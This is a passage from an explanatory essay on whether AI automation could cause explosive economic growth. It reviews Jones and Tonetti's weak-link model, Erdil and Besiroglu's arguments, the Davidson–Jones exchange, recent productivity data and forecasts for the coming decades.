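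Bayesian Investor goes further, arguing that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is largely right as a reading of the model, since its growth is limited by people, who improve slowly. But if σ stays low, the tasks at which machines improve most slowly would then hold back the others. Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so some scarcity would remain even if nobody had to work.

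Coey's most interesting objection is that Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task together, whereas inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding up production. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Cotton picking was an obvious bottleneck for decades before machines took it over. A large reward brings a solution sooner only if inventors know how to solve the problem. AI could change that by making research more productive, but that is a claim about the speed of automation.

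Coey also questions whether every task is done either by a person or by a machine. If AI makes people better at the bottleneck tasks they still do, human work could improve faster than it has since 1950, and growth could rise without further automation. Coey offers these ideas as possible extensions and concedes that people will keep using a working model until someone builds a better one.

Other economists have built models in which AI makes capital a better substitute for labour. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews this literature and finds that the change typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. A sustained fall in labour's share would therefore be a sign that human bottlenecks were losing their value. It would not be conclusive, because Farboodi and colleagues' model produces the same fall while tasks remain poor substitutes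 for one another.

σ itself could rise if AI allowed firms to redesign production so that it no longer needed a bottleneck task, as shoe factories did when they stopped carving lasts. Such cases seem to have been rare in the nineteenth century, since only 4% of hand operations disappeared when production moved to the factory.

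## Projections: what automating most of today's tasks would do to growth

Free farm work would have brought the America of 1800 a 7.2-fold gain. Spread over 200 years, that gain adds 1% a year to growth. It adds 10% a year if spread over 20 years and 22% if spread over 10. It passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, only if the whole change takes less than about seven and a half years.

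### The size of the gain and the time it takes

Jones and Tonetti calculate the one-off gain if AI did all of today's cognitive work in unlimited amounts and for free. They value this work at half of what labour earns, or a third of American output. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, output rises by only about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% gain from Charles Jones's latest article, but for half of all inputs instead of a third. The two results agree if the article uses a σ of 0.2.

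The 19% figure applies if the displaced people do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human work and the stock of machines stayed the same, the formula would give 48%.

Automating physical work as well makes the gain far larger. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments for and against such growth, considers an economy in which machines do 90% of all tasks almost for free and everyone works on the rest. Its formula gives a 100-fold gain with σ at 0.5, and about 27-fold at 0.3.

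The table shows how much each gain adds to annual growth, with σ at 0.3.

| What machines take over | Total gain | Over 200 years | Over 50 years | Over 20 years | Over 10 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's cognitive work, displaced people idle | 1.19 times | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 6% |
| Today's cognitive work, displaced people take other work | 1.48 times | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
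| Farm work in 1800, farmers take other work | 7.2 times | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 93% |
| 90% of all tasks, everyone works on the rest | 27 times | 1.7% | 7% | 18% | 39% | 199% |

On these figures, automating only cognitive work would not cause explosive growth even if it took three years, roughly Davidson's median estimate of the time AI would need to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Automating 90% of all work would cause explosive growth if it took 12 years or less.

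### What could slow the change

Machines must be built before they can replace workers. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, compared with roughly 4 billion human ones. China has had the fastest large build-up of capital on record, with sustained growth of about 10% a year and growth near 15% in single years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double the 15% figure. That may be optimistic, because China was mostly building kinds of factories and railways that already existed elsewhere.

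Firms also have to reorganise. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a 2026 paper that surveys this literature, describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms first spend heavily on new processes and skills, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment, and measured productivity rises only later. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 desert race for them.

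Governments could slow the change too, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They point out that England banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and that smugglers defeated both bans. This precedent is weaker than it looks because England was trying to keep its machines from foreigners, not to stop its own mills from using them. A rule that only a licensed doctor may prescribe drugs is much easier to enforce.

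### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate the coming decades with a model in which automation feeds on itself. New ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks and output rises. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas. The equation for research is

new ideas per year = q · R^λ · Q^φ,

where R is research spending, Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same spending yields only a quarter as many new ones.

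In the first version, AI continues past patterns, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American private business since 1950. In the March 2026 draft, growth per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. (A 13% gain over 40 years requires growth to average 0.3 points above trend, so growth probably reaches 2.5% well before 2075.) The gain in 2060 was 19% in the January draft and apparently 15% in Jones's May slides.

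In the second version, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, where the advantage over people is 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating. In the newer run on the May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

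### Why the last few per cent matter most

Each version has three possible endings. In one, machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task, capital's share of income rises to 100%, and growth explodes. In another, people always do 3% of the tasks. Growth rises for a long time and then falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. Capital's share of income falls to zero, because what machines make has become almost free and only the human tasks are still scarce. Jones and Tonetti suggest these human tasks might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom.

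In the middle case, the share of tasks done by humans approaches zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at around 36%, while growth keeps rising.

If AI follows past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A forecast of growth in 2050 therefore hardly depends on whether machines will eventually do 97% or 100% of tasks, although that share determines whether growth later collapses or explodes.

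The weak-link formula shows why the final tasks matter so much. If f is the share of tasks that people still do and the rest cost almost nothing, output is proportional to

(1 / f)^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.3, halving f multiplies output by 2.7, so a fall from 2% to 1% raises output by the same factor as a fall from 100% to 50%.

Erdil and Besiroglu use this property to argue that even steady automation could end in explosive growth. If machines take over 1% of a fixed list of tasks every year and σ is 0.3, automation adds 1.4 percentage points to annual growth at the start, 2.9 when people still do half of the list, 14 when they do a tenth and 29 when they do a twentieth. Nine decades of fairly ordinary growth would come before the explosion. But this schedule requires people to lose an ever larger fraction of their remaining tasks each year. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates for 1950 to 2023,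 that fraction stayed near 1.7%, which implies a constant growth rate.

In the middle case, long-run growth also depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly automation feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth per person eventually settles at

Φ · n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth, assumed to be 1% a year. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 if AI continues past patterns and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers. So even the cautious version leads to growth of 19% a year, though only in the very distant future.

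That 19% is extremely sensitive to the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ implies that if the true rate were half of what ChatGPT reported and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth would be 1.3% a year. The slow acceleration over the next few decades is a more useful result than the eventual growth rate.

### How AI could differ from earlier machines

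A combine harvester can't do a clerk's work, but AI might be able to do almost anyone's. Erdil and Besiroglu build their case for explosive growth on this difference. If AI can replace workers generally, investors can add labour to the economy the way they add machines, by paying for more of it. Their simplest model assumes no new technology at all:

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3,

where L includes both people and AI workers. In the long run, output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

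$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of income that people save. From estimates of how much computation a human brain does and what chips cost in 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, would then be enough.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. If the true amount is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their whole income. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would cancel a tenfold error in a little over eight years. But their cost estimate leaves out robots and the rise in chip prices if everyone wanted to buy AI workers at once. More importantly, the model assumes AI can already replace an average worker at everything. It shows what could happen once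 human work no longer limits output, but not how soon that might be.

AI might also automate research itself. Computers have helped researchers for decades, but people have still chosen the questions and run the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, works out when progress would speed up without more people or other outside inputs. A 1% rise in the level of technology would have to raise the flow of new technology by more than 1%, counting every feedback. In Jones and Tonetti's research equation, a 1% rise in ideas directly lowers the flow of new ones by 2%, so the extra research money from higher output has to raise the flow by more than 3%. By their figures for Φ, that money raises the flow by about 2.9% if AI continues past patterns and 6.2% if all machines improve like computers.

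Self-improvement in AI research could also fail for reasons that don't apply to the whole economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes making AI researchers more capable from making them cheaper to run. In its model, sustained acceleration needs both. Making AI researchers cheaper has the same role as population growth, since the same chips can run more of them. If AI gets cheaper but no more capable, people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

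Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a paper from April 2026, cites Benjamin Jones's argument that research steps that are hard to improve will limit what AI can add. It also describes a newer model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

Robots are the third difference, because software alone leaves physical work to people. In an earlier interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Erdil said that automating all remote jobs probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own. Benjamin Jones, who doubts that growth will explode, granted in the same article that robots that match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth".

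The cost of robots may not be a barrier for long. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot that does jobs such as spot welding. At that price, one robot for each of America's 165 million workers would cost $16.5 trillion, nearly a quarter of the country's capital stock. The country could invest that much in years rather than decades. However, a welding robot can't rewire a house, and nobody knows how much a robot capable of that would cost.

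### Objections that the simulations are too slow

Coey argues that AI may change the research equation itself. It could raise φ by making earlier work easier to find and combine, and raise λ by helping scientists choose better experiments. If AI continues past patterns, a very small increase in either would make growth explode instead of eventually settling at 19%, because Φ passes 1 once φ rises from −2 to about −1.85 or λ from 1 to about 1.05.

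But growth accelerates very slowly so close to the threshold, so income in 2060 would hardly change. Coey would need a much larger improvement in research or much faster machines to get fast growth within a few decades.

Coey adds, correctly, that the model can't represent AI that improves itself, because it has a single stock of ideas. The papers on self-improvement fill some of this gap by finding conditions under which AI progress accelerates. But faster AI progress isn't the same as faster growth in the whole economy, because better AI still has to do something useful in places like hospitals and building sites.

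The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in even the newer computer-industry run. The blogger attributes nearly all of this disagreement to expecting general-purpose robots by about 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower version implies that they will arrive in the 2040s or later. The blogger's main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, a trend the blogger believes will carry over to physical work.

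That step is the weakest part of the argument. METR's tasks take place on a computer, where AI can practise millions of times at little cost. Erdil and Besiroglu, who are sympathetic to explosive growth, considered the difficulty of physical tasks one of the more compelling reasons it might not happen. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies that robots now have software that can learn, and mostly need more computing power and data, and ordinary hardware engineering. Even with such robots, the blogger expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth.

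### Objections that explosive growth is implausible

Open Philanthropy published reviews alongside Davidson's 2021 study. In one, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones considered 30% growth very unlikely. He objected to Davidson's use of the last tenfold rise in growth as a precedent for another, because the ratio depends on a guess about ancient growth. If growth was once 0.03%, the same reasoning would make 300% plausible. History shows more reliably that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

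Davidson agreed that the ratio is uncertain, but imagined economists in 1600 using Jones's argument to wrongly dismiss 3% growth. The example is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth merely because it has never happened, but it is little evidence that such growth will happen.

Jones also stressed how much would have to change. At 30% growth a year, income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years. Moving from horses to aeroplanes required airports, pilots and supply chains, and the owners of the next technology would have to replace all of that in a few years while airlines and pilots tried to stop them. Davidson replied that much growth needs no new infrastructure. Giving everyone in the world what people with $1 million a year consume would multiply average income by 100, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth.

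Jones was right to call this a different argument. Poor countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and it isn't clear how AI would fix those problems. Davidson answered that some of this failure comes from a shortage of skilled people, which AI could relieve.

Jones and Davidson disagreed most sharply about bottlenecks. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. They used the same formula, but Davidson set σ at 2/3, while Jones's result implies a σ of about 0.37. With Davidson's value, free cognitive work would multiply today's output by 2.25 even if the displaced workers stayed idle. Spread over three years, that is growth of 31% a year, instead of the 6% in the table. Studies of how firms respond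 to higher wages support the lower value of σ.

Davidson and Jones's views were closer by the end of the exchange. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI stayed limited to services, and that 30% growth is less plausible the longer it has to last. Jones found 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

### Should an approaching explosion already show in the data?

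Growth has always taken time to speed up, so it seems reasonable to expect some sign before it explodes. Benjamin Jones made a version of this argument in the same review. The number of calculations a dollar buys had grown by more than 30% a year for decades, and computers had spread through production and research, but economic growth had not accelerated.

The latest American figures show no clear acceleration either. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, where better robots should raise productivity early, the rate was only 0.3%. Single quarters are noisy, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The other three quarters must therefore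 have averaged about 1.6% a year. Output per hour in private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, so growth in the past year was slightly below that average.

Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) is more positive, noting that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic and that weak hiring may be limiting it.

These figures are good evidence that the United States is not on the path of the computer-industry simulation, in which growth starts at 4.2% and passes 6% by 2030. Output per hour and income per person are different measures, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. The figures fit the simulation in which AI continues past patterns, but figures from almost any ordinary year would too, because growth in that simulation is still less than a tenth of a point above trend in 2026.

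The faster automation happens, the less warning there would be in the growth data. If machines took over one percentage point of a fixed list of tasks each year, automation would already be adding more than 9% a year to growth a decade before it added 29%. If AI went from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them in three years, statisticians might see only one or two unusual years first. Ordinary growth in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about growth in 2035.

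People who expect explosive growth can also appeal to the J-curve, since firms may look unproductive while they reorganise. This is a fair point, but it could be used to explain slow growth in any year. Evidence that firms are now spending unusually large amounts on reorganisation would make it more convincing.

### What informed people expect in late 2026

The lowest of the well-known estimates is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. The larger figure would raise TFP growth in American private business from its average of 1.2% a year since 1950 to 1.9%, an impressive improvement but far short of explosive growth.

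Conversable Economist expects modest effects for at least a decade or two. Charles Jones also expects large gains to take time, but believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. By contrast, Bayesian Investor expects 30% growth by 2040. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century.

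In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, the open-ended tasks would be the weak links.

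Erdil's timeline has become much shorter. In the earlier interview for Understanding AI, Erdil expected AI to take about 40 years to automate all remote jobs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, people in 2040 would still be doing nearly four-fifths of the tasks they do today.
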